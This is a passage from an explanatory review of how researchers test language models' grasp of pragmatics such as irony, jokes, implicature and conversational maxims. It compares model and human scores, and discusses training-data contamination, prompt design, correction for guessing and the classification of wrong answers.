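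The 60 extended items cover humour, irony and maxims, the three tasks on which the 2022 models did worst. In one maxims item, Mark tells Tom that he is ready to go home. Tom says he has only just arrived, and Mark replies, "Good, perfect timing," meaning that Tom can drive him home now. Cao and colleagues shortened the scenes and changed the characters' names to make a model less likely to recognise the programme, but they kept the wording of the dialogue. They wrote the answer options themselves, except for the correct ending of each joke, which is the line from the script.

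They tested eight models, four from Chinese developers and four from American ones, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. Each score combines results from three wordings of the instructions. The table gives the average accuracy on humour, irony and maxims, the tasks in both the constructed and the extended part. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 23%.

| | English stories | English television | Chinese stories | Chinese television |
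|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 99% | 87% | 96% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 71% | 85% | 82% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 51% | 75% | 59% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68% | 41% | 54% | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55% | 39% | 58% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 41% | 50% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 35% | 34% | 26% |
| Native speakers | – | 77% | – | 83% |

In both languages, every model did worse overall on the television dialogue than on the constructed short stories, although a few scores on single tasks went up. Gemini-3.5-Flash, the best model in the group, averaged about 97% over all seven English constructed tasks, but its score on the three shared tasks fell by 12 points in English and 6 in Chinese.

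Cao and colleagues suggest that longer dialogue is harder because the reader has to combine information from several turns and pick up implicit social cues. That is plausible, but the two parts also differ in their authors, answer options and jokes. The native speakers took only the television items, so nobody knows how far people's scores would fall between the two parts. The television items are answerable, though, since these speakers beat most of the models on them.

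The human scores also raise a question about the answer key. The English speakers, ten Cambridge students, chose the scripted punchline only 66% of the time. In one item, Jake has just broken up with his girlfriend, a friend tells him to look on the bright side, and Jake asks what the bright side is. The correct ending is that there are only nine more months to Comic-Con. This is funnier if the reader knows that the characters are devoted to comic books, but the shortened scene, with its changed names, no longer shows this. Gemini-3.5-Flash beat the human average on all three tasks in English and on two of the three in Chinese. It chose the scripted punchline 78% of the time, so it agreed with the scriptwriters more often than the students did, but it may not have understood the jokes better.

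Averaged over all eleven tasks, the four Chinese models rose from 67% in English to 71% in Chinese, while the other four fell from 66% to 56%. The three Llama models account for almost all of that fall, and Gemini-3.5-Flash lost less than a point. Harder items alone don't explain this pattern, because they should have lowered every model's score. Cao and colleagues think the cause may be the languages in the training data, which was only about 8% multilingual for Llama 3. If so, knowledge of Chinese is an auxiliary task demand for the Llama models, and their Chinese scores understate whatever ability they have to infer what speakers mean.

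When the models chose wrongly on the English stories, they chose the literal option 79% of the time. Asking a model to consider the speaker's thoughts and intentions before answering cut that share to 73% but raised accuracy by less than three points, because other wrong answers replaced some of the literal ones. On the television items, the models' errors were more often literal than people's, especially for Chinese irony, where 76% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because it is based on only 20 errors, three of them literal, made by ten people who answered 20 items each and got 90% right.

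### Right answers without the utterance

Hu and colleagues removed the story from their items but kept the utterance. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) removed both in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*.

Their test has 271 items, 46 of which are uses of "some" from recorded telephone conversations. In one, a speaker says that some places "really nail them for tax". The prompt contains this remark and an interpretation, that some but not all places do so, and the model has to judge whether the interpretation is true or false. It gets the item right if it gives "True" a higher probability than "False". In the control, the prompt contains only the interpretation, with a question about what the model would believe from its prior knowledge.

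Two large open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and seven smaller models got all 46 items right without being given the utterance. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested 144 short invented dialogues in which somebody answers a question indirectly.

| | "Some", with utterance | "Some", without | Invented dialogues, with utterance | Invented dialogues, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 100% | 77% | 88% |
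| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 69% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 83% | 96% | 81% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 100% | 27% | 98% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 100% | Not tested | 91% | Not tested |

A model could get a perfect score without the utterance. It could rely on general knowledge, because few things are true of all places and "some but not all" is a safe guess on most topics. It may also have learned that "some" usually goes with "not all", whatever the sentence is about. Or it may tend to answer "True". The implied belief is the correct answer to every item, so a model that always answers "True" scores 100%, and one that always answers "False" scores zero, as Qwen3 0.6B did throughout.

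A bias towards "True" probably explains much of the result for Llama 3.2 3B, which did far better without the utterance than with it. The bias can't fully explain the results for the two largest models, because neither answered "True" to everything. On a further set of 50 implicatures from real conversations, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 64% of the implied beliefs without the utterance and Qwen 2.5 72B accepted only 46%. If the test had an equal number of items whose correct answer is "False", for instance that all places nail them for tax, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

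On the invented dialogues, GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 37 points higher when it could see what the speaker said. A researcher would hope for this result, but the wording of the question also changed, so some of the difference may come from the wording. The human scores come from people who rated how likely each implied belief was after reading the utterance. Nobody asked people to rate the beliefs without the utterance, and they might also agree then that some but not all places nail them for tax.

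The second half of the experiment is harder to pass by guessing. The speaker adds a remark that cancels the implicature, such as "i think they all do that now", and the model passes if its probability for "not all" goes down. Prior knowledge about taxes doesn't help, because it is the same before and after the remark. Qwen3 4B got all 46 "some" items right both with and without the utterance, but its probability for "not all" fell after the cancellation in only 30% of them. Its perfect recognition score was therefore poor evidence that it understood the implicature. Qwen3 32B passed 98% of these items, and people passed all of them.

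This measure also has flaws. A fall of any size counts, so a model whose probabilities moved at random would pass about half the time. For OpenAI's models, the researchers had to estimate each probability from ten sampled answers. If all ten were "False" before the added remark, the estimate was already zero and could not fall, so the model failed the item. This may partly explain why GPT-5.4 passed only 38% of the cancellations in real conversations, while people passed 92%.

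### Published items and training data

A model might also answer correctly because it has read the item before, which researchers call contamination. Contamination covers more than exact copies. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several sources: paraphrases, translations and discussions of test questions in training data, instruction-tuning sets that contain similar questions, and developers who include the test on purpose.

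The items from the MIT battery have had many chances to enter models' training data. Hu and colleagues put the full set online, and their paper prints an example from each task, including the one about Nate, with the correct answer marked. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues drew on these materials, among others, for their invented dialogues, and Cao and colleagues print further items with the right answers in bold. Most of this appeared after the 2022 models were trained, but Gemini-3.5-Flash, a 2026 model, may have been trained on all of it.

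The television dialogue is no safer from memorisation, because Cao and colleagues took the English scenes from a public website of transcripts and kept the wording. A model that remembers the episode could recognise the scripted punchline among four endings that the researchers wrote. But models can't always recall the texts they were trained on. Transcripts of such a popular series are probably in many training sets, yet Llama-3.3-70B chose the right punchline only 27% of the time.

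The most direct evidence that a model was trained on a test item is finding the item in its training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that searches very large text collections for exact strings. The tool identified 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, as contaminated in DCLM-baseline, an open training corpus. Such a search works only if the developer has published the training text, and exact matching misses paraphrases.

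For closed models, researchers have to test the model itself. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, did this with four well-known psychological questionnaires and 21 models. They hid the most informative word in each statement, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the model to fill it in. GPT-5 recovered 79% of the hidden words and the average model 39%. They also asked models for the text of an item, giving only the questionnaire's name and the item's number. GPT-5's answers were closer to the originals than a general description of the trait would be, but the average model's were not.

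These results suggest that GPT-5 has memorized the questionnaires. They are harder to interpret for the other models, because a model can guess some of the missing words without having seen the questionnaires, and Han and colleagues had no uncontaminated model to compare with. Han and colleagues also didn't measure whether memorizing a questionnaire changes a model's answers to it.

The same method would work better on the MIT stories if researchers hid a detail that can't be inferred from the rest of the story. For example, the children in the irony item are named Stefan and Kim. A model that repeatedly supplies "Kim" after "Stefan and" was almost certainly trained on the item, but a model that fails may also have been trained on it without retaining the name.

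Unexpectedly good scores may have causes other than exposure, though some researchers treat them as a sign of it. *LingGym* (2025) is a test built from reference grammars that are freely available online. All the models beat the 25% chance level even when they received only sentences from the languages, without the grammatical information they needed, and the paper attributes this to memorisation. That may be right for grammars, but in the experiment on "some", models got every item right without the utterance, which they could have done through common sense or a habit of answering "True". A score of 97% on published items therefore doesn't show that a model has memorised them or that it worked out what the speakers meant.

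*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using models in place of human raters, recommends auditing the training data where it is open and otherwise using material that is very unlikely to have been in it. For pragmatic items, the best way to measure the effect of exposure would be to write new stories, check that people find them as easy as the old ones, and see whether the model does worse on them. With 20 items in each set and accuracy around 85% on both, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so researchers could detect only a very large effect. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 100 items per set. Researchers could reach that number by pooling the seven tasks, but they could not then tell which tasks exposure had helped with.

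## Instructions: what people were told and what models are told

New stories with fresh human norms would avoid the problem of memorised items, but people and models would still be prepared differently. A participant in a psychology experiment reads an instruction sheet, often tries an example, and knows that the researcher wants sensible answers, whereas a model receives only a prompt.

### Same words, same information or same understanding

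Researchers often report that they gave a model "the same instructions" as people, which could mean several things. The strictest meaning is that the prompt copies the instruction sheet word for word. A looser meaning is that the model gets the same information, in whatever words suit it. For example, people who see four buttons on a screen know how to answer, while a model has to be told. The phrase could also mean that the instructions have the same effect, so that the person and the model end up trying to do the same task.

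The same instruction can affect people and models differently. Hu and colleagues left the human instructions' request for speed out of their prompts. A person can respond to that request by giving up some accuracy, but GPT-2 does the same amount of computation for each token whatever the prompt says, so it can't speed up.

A fair comparison requires models and people to understand the instructions in the same way, which is the hardest requirement to check. Good answers don't prove that they do. Centaur, a language model further trained on cognitive tasks, performs well across 160 psychological experiments, according to Liu and Ding's (2025) preprint *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* They asked whether it understood those tasks or exploited superficial statistical cues, and concluded that its understanding of instructions is fundamentally limited.

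### One experiment, two procedures

Hu and colleagues describe their human procedure most fully for the 30 people who answered the items without the stories. These people otherwise followed the protocol of the original experiment.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A short English test and ten sentence completions | None |
| Instructions | Before the first item | In front of every item |
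| Last sentence of the instructions | "Please answer as quickly as possible" | "The answer options are 1, 2, 3, or 4" |
| Practice | One training trial | None |
| Session | 105 items, grouped by task, in random order | Each item alone |
| Added labels | None | "Task:", "Scenario:", "Options:", "Answer:" (for jokes, "Joke:" and "Punchlines:") |

Asking people to answer quickly may have lowered their scores. The 30 participants spent about 11 seconds on each item, enough to read a remark and four or five options but not to think about them for long. If time pressure makes people interpret remarks more literally, as some experiments on the word "some" suggest, the models were compared with a lower human score than people with more time would have reached, though nobody has measured how much lower.

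Grouping the items by task probably helped people. Someone who has just explained 15 ironic remarks will expect the sixteenth to be ironic too. The literal answer is never correct on these five tasks, and an attentive participant might notice this without any feedback. The models couldn't learn from earlier items because each prompt contained only one. But people also get tired, especially over the eight hours of testing in the original battery, and this could lower their scores. The published scores don't show which effect is larger.

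Researchers can instead drop the session for humans and give each person only one test item. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), each participant completed two practice items, read one test sentence and answered one question about it. This avoids fatigue and learning, but collecting 30 answers to each of the 105 pragmatic items this way would take 3,150 people instead of 30.

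### What the question gives away

The instructions also differ from task to task. Most of them name a goal, and most items repeat it in the question.

| Task | Goal in the instructions | Question in the example item |
|---|---|---|
| Deceits | Decide why the character responds in a certain way | "Why has Henry responded in such a way?" |
| Maxims | Decide why the character responds in a certain way | "Why has Jane responded like this?" |
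| Indirect speech | Decide what the character is trying to convey | "What might she be trying to convey?" |
| Irony | Decide what the character is trying to convey | "What did the father want to convey?" |
| Metaphor | None, beyond choosing the best answer | "What does Bob mean?" |
| Humour | Choose the ending that makes the joke funny | None |
| Coherence | Decide whether two sentences form a coherent story | None |

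A difference in score between metaphor and irony could come partly from the instructions, since only the irony prompt tells the reader to look for what a character wants to convey. But the instructions for irony and indirect speech are identical, so they can't explain why the models scored lower on irony. The prompts for deceits and maxims also share a goal, so the instructions probably didn't cause the gap between them.

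The questions themselves hint at the answer. If Nate's wife only wanted to know his plans, few people would describe her as "trying to convey" something rather than asking. The wording suggests that her question carries a further message, which counts against the literal option before the reader has thought about the garbage. "Why has Henry responded in such a way?" similarly suggests that his answer is odd. "What does Bob mean?" is more neutral, though people tend to ask it when a meaning is not obvious.

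People read the same questions, so the hint doesn't necessarily favour the models, but it does change what a high score shows. A reader who picks the right answer has found the hidden meaning after a hint to look for one. In conversation nobody gives that hint, and much of the skill is noticing that a speaker means more than they say. Geurts and Pouscoulous had the same worry about asking people directly whether "some" implies "not all".

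A reader who treats the question as a signal to avoid the literal option would wrongly answer items whose literal answer is correct, such as the version of the vase story in which Dan sincerely blames the dog.

### A short prompt that reversed a result

A well-known case of mismatched instructions comes from grammar. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, re-examined experiments by Yair Lakretz and colleagues on sentences with one clause nested inside another. One such sentence begins "The actors that the boy behind the daughters". The subject of the next verb is "boy", so the verb should be "interrupts", but the plural nouns on either side of "boy" make "interrupt" an easy mistake. A model passes if it gives the correct form the higher probability.

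People had seemed better than models at the hardest of these sentences, but the people had completed 40 training trials with feedback after each, while the models had received only the beginning of each sentence. Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters, by putting a few correct sentences before the test sentence, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy." None of these examples was of the hardest type, and they shared no nouns or verbs with the test sentences.

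| Hardest sentence type | Errors |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla, no examples | 92% |
| Chinchilla, two examples | 19% |
| Chinchilla, eight examples | 16% |
| People, first such sentence after training | 54% |

Guessing would give a 50% error rate. The human advantage disappeared when the model was given two examples, and the model then made fewer errors than people on every type of sentence in the experiment.

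The examples probably didn't teach Chinchilla grammar, since it still did much better than people when given eight examples without any nested clauses. Lampinen's explanation is that the model had learned to continue all sorts of internet text, including hurried forum posts full of grammatical errors, and the examples showed it that the sentences here should be careful ones. People already knew this because they were taking part in an experiment.

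An instruction like those given to people did not have the same effect. Lampinen told the model that it was about to take part in a study on language comprehension and should use correct grammar, but its errors hardly changed. Introducing the sentences as examples from the linguist Noam Chomsky worked better, although the model still did worse than chance on the hardest type. Copying the human instructions would therefore have been a poor way to convey the task to this model.

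The comparison is still uneven because the people read Italian and looked for errors, while the model read English and predicted a verb. Lampinen's result shows that the earlier experiments had not established a human advantage, but it is weaker evidence that Chinchilla was better at grammar than people. Most current models are also instruction-tuned, so a plain request for correct grammar would probably have more effect today.

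### When the task hides the ability

Chinchilla's failure without examples illustrates how an auxiliary task demand can keep a test from revealing what a model knows. Hu and Frank examined whether such demands hurt weaker models more. They measured the same ability in two ways, one more demanding than the other, and called the difference in performance the demand gap.

In one of Hu and Frank's tests, the model had to predict the last word of a passage. In the less demanding version, they gave the model only the passage and recorded the probability of the correct word. In the more demanding version, they put the question "What word is most likely to come next in the following text?" before the passage and recorded the probability of the same word as the answer. The models generally did worse on the second version, which requires them to interpret a question about prediction as well as to predict.

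They ran 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned. The gap shrank as the models got larger for word prediction, grammaticality judgements and an analogy test, but the trend was not statistically significant for a set of trick arithmetic problems. In one model they examined at ten points during its training, abilities also appeared earlier on the less demanding tests.

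This affects how to read the 2022 pragmatic scores, because some of the models scored were smaller than any that Hu and Frank tested. GPT-2 spread its probability evenly over the answer numbers. It may not have understood why Nate's wife asked her question, or it may not have learned to treat a numbered list as a set of answers. In the second case, the test didn't measure its understanding of hints. The jump in accuracy above a billion parameters may therefore partly reflect a better ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

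Hu and Frank distinguish a test's demands from its difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still measures only arithmetic. Turning the sums into word problems adds a demand, because the test then also measures reading. They admit that they judged informally which version was more demanding, but they did so before seeing the scores. The order matters because calling a test demanding only because models fail it doesn't explain why they fail.

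Gibbs and Colston (2020) argue in *Pragmatics Always Matters* that no measure of pragmatic understanding is free of task demands, even for people, because participants always have their own goals and form their own idea of what an experiment requires. In one of their examples, people read "My marriage is an icebox" more slowly when a speaker is describing his marriage than when he is answering the question "Are you happy in your marriage?" After that question, readers only need to understand that the answer is "no", and they needn't work out whether the marriage is cold, confining or stuck.

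A multiple-choice question can have the same effect. Someone choosing among four explanations of "Are you going out?" needs to understand only enough to rule out three of them. Gibbs and Colston also suggest that theories of pragmatics may need tailoring to each experimental task. Taken literally, this would make it hard to learn anything general from experiments. Other researchers prefer to rely on findings that recur across tasks, though Gibbs and Colston doubt that many do. Either way, a score on the Nate item measures how well a reader does with that combination of story, question and options.

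### Practice trials and conversation history

Giving a model practice seems fair if people had it, but it doesn't always help. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) used a memory task in which the participant sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter two places back, or three places back in a harder version. People usually go through a short demonstration with an experimenter first. Models got a similar demonstration, with feedback, until they gave two correct answers in a row. Gemma 2 27B then did better on the two-back task and worse on the three-back one. Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 99% on two-back and dropped significantly on three-back. The practice dialogue also takes up space in the prompt, and the model may confuse the practice letters with the test letters.

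In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2024) ran 12 psycholinguistic experiments on ChatGPT and Vicuna, a smaller open model. They rewrote the instructions as chat messages, such as "I'd like to play a sentence completion game with you." ChatGPT went through many trials in one conversation, as a person would, because sessions with it were hard to get at the time. Vicuna was given one trial per conversation.

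One of the experiments tested inferences from short stories. Sharon steps on a piece of glass while swimming, and participants say whether she cut her foot. In one version she then calls desperately for help, which makes sense only if she was hurt. In the other she had been looking for her watch. People infer the cut more readily in the first version, and so did ChatGPT, which said yes 51% of the time for the first and 26% for the second. Vicuna said yes 25% and 20% of the time, not a significant difference.

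ChatGPT reproduced the human pattern in ten experiments and Vicuna in seven. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to Vicuna's smaller size, which is plausible, but ChatGPT's session was also more like a human's, since its earlier answers stayed in the conversation and could have influenced later ones. The researchers list differences from the human procedures among the limitations of their study.

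Recent experiments have used both approaches, depending on their question. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) ran every trial in a new session so that no trial could influence another. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) kept each instruction, response and piece of feedback in the conversation. The models followed instructions from one speaker, who was either literal or left things to be inferred, and then from a second speaker with the other style. A model can learn how a speaker talks only if it has access to what that speaker said earlier. For the MIT items, it would be sensible to run both versions, since nobody has shown that a block of 20 ironic remarks has the same effect on a model as on a person.

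### Copying the instructions or adapting them

One argument for copying the human instructions word for word is that the human norms were collected with that wording. If people would answer differently after different instructions, the old norms are the wrong standard for the new prompt. Copying also limits researchers' freedom to choose among prompts. Someone who tries ten prompts and reports the best has given the model a better chance than people had, since they read only one version.

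The main reply is that giving people and models the same instructions can still mean treating them differently. Chinchilla did not follow an instruction that people would have understood, and a model can't speed up when asked to. People also know things that the instruction sheet leaves out, such as what an experiment is and that someone is paying them to answer carefully.

Another argument for adapting the instructions is that psychologists often run pilot studies and revise their own instructions until participants understand them. Lampinen argues that if researchers refined the human materials in this way, optimising the model's prompt may be necessary for a fair comparison. He also recommends giving the model examples if people had them, and using several different prompts so that the result doesn't depend on one.

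An adapted prompt can give away the answers, which is a bigger problem for pragmatics than for grammar. Lampinen's examples showed the model what correct sentences look like without telling it which verb to choose. But if a pragmatic prompt includes a worked example in which "It's cold in here" means "please shut the window", the example shows the model that the hidden meaning is the right kind of answer, as it is for every other item. Adding an example whose literal reading is correct would help to balance the prompt. A researcher who wants to match the human procedure could use the training trial that people saw, if its content survives in the records.

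The newest large project, *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is meant to avoid the choice by producing the human and model versions of each experiment from one source. The team converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common file format, and a program turns each file into a web page for people and a prompt for models. Researchers compared the converted experiments with the originals, and the team also asked the original authors whether the instructions and framing were identical or close enough.

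They then had new participants do some of the converted experiments to test whether the rewriting had changed the task. In 15 randomly chosen experiments with 521 people, the new averages matched the original human averages with an R² of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, reached 0.62 on the same experiments. If the conversion had garbled the instructions, the new participants' results should also have drifted from the originals. An instruction could still be clear to people but unclear to the model.

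Even here the two versions differ. The model receives the instructions again with every trial and must answer in a fixed computer-readable format. Its prompt also begins, "You are a participant in a cognitive science experiment." This could mean that the model should try to get the answer right or that it should answer as people typically do. Both readings lead to the same option for Nate and the garbage, but they might not for the jokes from *The Big Bang Theory*, where people often did not choose the scripted ending. When Wu and colleagues want to predict how people would answer, they use a separate prompt that tells the model to estimate the responses of a group instead of answering as one participant.

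Sentences like this usually go into the system prompt, text that comes before the conversation and that users of a chat website normally can't see. A reporting checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) therefore has an item for system-level instructions, and the paper reproduces its own instructions word for word. It also reports that an earlier version of one task's wording, used for part of the study, had missing spaces and did not state that a probability was 50%. Readers can judge whether such errors matter only if they can see the exact text the model received.

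## Matching the answer options across tasks

A model taking one of these tests usually has to pick from a list of answers, and the list affects its score. Researchers can show people and models the same options, give every task the same number of options, and use the same kinds of wrong answer in every task. Each kind of matching allows a different comparison.

Giving people and models the same answer options lets a researcher compare them on a single task. Hu and colleagues did this, and they chose prompting partly because it let them show models almost exactly what people had seen. In Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' study, models gave true/false judgements while people rated likelihood, so some of the difference between them may come from the response format.

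Accuracy is hard to compare across tasks that have different numbers of answer options. If models score 74% on coherence and 61% on humour, they may be better at coherence, or the coherence task may have fewer wrong answers to choose from. The seven tasks in the MIT battery have between two and five options. This variation hardly mattered to the psychologists, who were comparing people, but it matters a good deal to anyone ranking the tasks by difficulty.

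### Correcting for chance

The usual solution is to adjust each score for guessing. Suppose a reader knows the answers to a share a of the items and picks at random on the rest. With k options, a random pick is right 1/k of the time, so the reader's accuracy is

p = a + (1 − a) / k

and solving for a gives

a = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The result is 0 for someone who guesses throughout, 1 for a perfect score, and negative for someone who does worse than guessing. The table applies the formula to the English PILAPS scores, averaged over the eight models that Cao and colleagues tested.

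| Task | Options | Accuracy from guessing | Average accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect speech | 4 | 25% | 86.67% | 0.82 |
| Deceit | 4 | 25% | 83.33% | 0.78 |
| Metaphor | 5 | 20% | 75.62% | 0.70 |
| Coherence | 2 | 50% | 74.27% | 0.49 |
| Maxims | 4 | 25% | 68.33% | 0.58 |
| Irony | 4 | 25% | 65.67% | 0.54 |
| Humour | 5 | 20% | 61.25% | 0.52 |

Coherence drops from fourth place to last, and the other six tasks keep their order. Its last place is not secure, because it is only 0.03 below humour. Humour has 20 items, so one more or one fewer correct answer from each of the eight models would change its corrected score by 0.06.

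The correction can change which task a weak model appears to do best. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the eight, scored 52.5% on coherence, 45% on metaphor and 23% on humour, but its corrected scores are 0.05, 0.31 and 0.04. It was close to guessing on coherence and showed some ability on metaphor. Raw scores also make the benchmark's brief dialogues, which have two options, look easier than they are. The models averaged 70% on these dialogues and 54% on ironic remarks from television, but the corrected scores are 0.41 and 0.39.

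Examiners have corrected true/false tests in this way since 1920, according to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives the general version for school tests, which subtracts the number of wrong answers divided by k − 1 from the number of right answers. A model that gets 12 of 20 five-option jokes right scores 12 − 8/4 = 10 out of 20, which matches the 0.5 given by the formula above. Frary points out that when nobody skips a question, the correction leaves test takers in the same order. It therefore can't change which of two models is better at irony, but it can change how irony compares with tasks that have a different number of options.

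Some recent AI benchmarks make the same adjustment. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies it question by question because its questions have different numbers of options. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, awards a point for each right answer and deducts 1/(k − 1) for each wrong one. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024) instead divides accuracy by the chance level. Division is a poor choice when tasks have different numbers of options, because the highest possible score then differs between tasks. On the PILAPS averages, it would lift humour from last place to fourth, with a score of 3.06, and put coherence last, with 1.49. But a perfect score on coherence would be only 2, which is lower than the score for getting 61% of the jokes right.

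### Why the correction is only approximate

The formula assumes that a reader either knows the answer or picks blindly among all the options, but people often know enough to rule out at least one option. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called this assumption "usually totally implausible".

A reader of the Nate item may see that his wife isn't asking him to bring friends over or to spend more time with the family, but then guess between the intended and literal meanings. On items like this, the reader will get half right, for a corrected score of 0.33. On five-option items, a reader who narrows the list to two and guesses will score 0.38. Guessing on a two-option task gives a corrected score of 0. The formula therefore gives credit for ruling out implausible options, and the coherence task has none to rule out. This may be part of the reason coherence comes last.

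The opposite problem arises when one wrong option is especially attractive. On a four-option task, a reader who takes every remark literally gets a corrected score of −0.33, the lowest possible, while someone guessing at random averages 0.

The models' errors on PILAPS were far from random. The eight models gave 206 wrong answers on the English irony items. About 193 were literal, 12 were loosely connected to the story, and one was unrelated to it. An example of an unrelated option is that a runner who has just won a race needs a new computer. Random errors would have included about 69 of each type. Each irony item has four options, but these models were effectively choosing between barely more than two. A better baseline than 1/k would be a model's accuracy when it sees only the question and the options, since this would show how well it can do without the story.

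Cao and colleagues avoided part of the problem by leaving coherence out of their statistical comparison of the tasks, because its higher chance level makes raw accuracy harder to compare. The other six tasks still differed significantly (p = 0.001). Some of these six have four options and others five, but that changes the chance level by only 5 points, while the gap between indirect speech and humour is 25 points. Coherence and the brief dialogues remain in each model's overall average. Guessing throughout would give an average of about 28%, so Llama-3.2-3B's 36% in Chinese is about 8 points above chance.

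### Wrong answers of different kinds

Even if every task had the same number of options, their mistakes would not be comparable, because the wrong options differ. Cao and colleagues sorted the psychologists' 13 labels for wrong options into four groups. A literal answer takes the remark at face value. A wrong inference goes beyond the literal meaning but reaches the wrong conclusion, such as that Henry wants his mother to believe he has been watching TV. An associative answer borrows words or ideas from the story, and an unrelated answer has nothing to do with what the speaker meant.

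For each task, the table shows how many wrong options of each kind the example items contain. It also compares the share of errors that would be literal if a model picked among the wrong options at random with the actual share across the eight models in English.

| Task | Literal | Wrong inference | Associative | Unrelated | Literal share if random | Actual literal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
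| Deceit | 1 | 2 | – | – | 33% | 76% |
| Indirect speech | 1 | – | 2 | – | 33% | 95% |
| Irony | 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 33% | 94% |
| Maxims | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 33% | 72% |
| Metaphor | 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 50% | 88% |
| Humour | 1 | – | 1 | 2 | 25% | 48% |

Coherence is missing because its only wrong answer is the opposite of the right one, which says nothing about why somebody chose it.

On all six tasks, the models chose literal answers more often than random errors would produce, so they do prefer literal answers. It is much less clear how the strength of this preference differs between tasks. The models' errors were more often literal on metaphor than on maxims, but metaphor items offer two literal options and maxims items offer only one.

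Researchers also disagree about what counts as literal. One wrong reading of Bob's remark about squirrels is that the investors enjoy picking nuts as much as squirrels do. Hu and colleagues describe this reading as figurative, while Cao and colleagues classify it as literal. In the humour task, the "literal" option is a sensible, unfunny ending, such as Martha asking for eight pieces of pie because she has five people coming to dessert, and doesn't interpret anything. Picking it means missing a joke, which is a different mistake from misunderstanding a person, such as thinking that the father in the car enjoys his children's fighting.

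Averaging over tasks also hides the fact that some tasks lack some error families. Wrong inferences make up about 7% of the models' English errors on the short stories, but only the deceit, maxims and metaphor tasks offer them as answers. Cao and colleagues count a family as zero in any task that doesn't offer it. The figure is about 15% over the three tasks that do offer wrong inferences.

Comparisons between people and models on the same task avoid these difficulties, because both had the same wrong options. When the English speakers missed the punchline of a television joke, they chose an unrelated ending 59% of the time. That is not far above the 50% that random errors would give, since two of the four wrong endings are unrelated. People chose the sensible ending in 21% of their errors and the models in 38%, against 25% for random errors. The human figures come from 68 wrong answers by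 ten people, but they suggest that models are more likely than people to choose the sensible ending when they miss the punchline.

Human scores on the same items also help to separate tasks that are hard for people too from tasks that are hard mainly for models. Humour was the models' worst English television task, at 42%, but people scored only 66% on it. The models were 24 points behind people on humour, 26 on maxims and 31 on irony, so irony was their weakest task relative to people.

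### The same story, three ways of answering

Human scores are a good baseline for a language model only if the model has the same answer options that people had. People's answers depend on how researchers let them respond, sometimes enough to reverse a conclusion.

In *Lost your marbles?* (2014), Degen and Goodman told three groups the same story and changed only the response they asked for. Ann's nephew has hidden her marbles in shoe boxes, and Ann opens the boxes one after another. In one version she is determined to find every marble, while in the other any marble will do because her nephew is crying for one to play with. She owns either 4 marbles or 16. She finds a box and says, "I found some of the marbles."

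One group of 48 people saw that the box held all of the marbles and clicked "yes" or "no" to say whether Ann's statement was true. They clicked "no" more often when she had wanted every marble and when there were only 4, which she could have counted at a glance. Both effects make sense, because "all" would have been the obvious word in these situations.

Another 52 people saw the same full box and a blank in place of the word "some". They used sliders to rate how likely Ann was to use each of four words. Again, they rated "some" as less likely when Ann wanted every marble and when she had only 4.

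The last 48 people read Ann's sentence without seeing what she had found. They saw five boxes, which held none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of her marbles, and rated how likely she was to have found each box. The full box got between 9% and 13% of the total rating in every version of the story. Neither Ann's goal nor the number of marbles made a detectable difference.

This is surprising, because working out the situation from somebody's words is what listeners do every day, while few people go around judging whether sentences are true. Degen and Goodman think that the first two groups were really reporting what they expected a speaker to say. The third group had to take a further step and reason back from the word to the box. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a box given the word is proportional to two things multiplied together:

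P(box | "some") ∝ P("some" | box) × P(box)

P(box) is how likely the listener thought the box was before Ann spoke. Suppose Ann says "some" 94% of the time when she has found part of the set. When she has found all of it, she says "some" 10% of the time if she wanted every marble and 25% if any marble would do. A listener who first thinks a full box is 20% likely ends at 3% if she wanted every marble and 6% if any would do. The change in goal more than doubles how often Ann says "some" after finding everything, but it moves the listener by only about 4 points. A listener who starts at 80% ends at 30% and 52%, respectively. Context therefore has little visible effect when people already doubt that she found everything.

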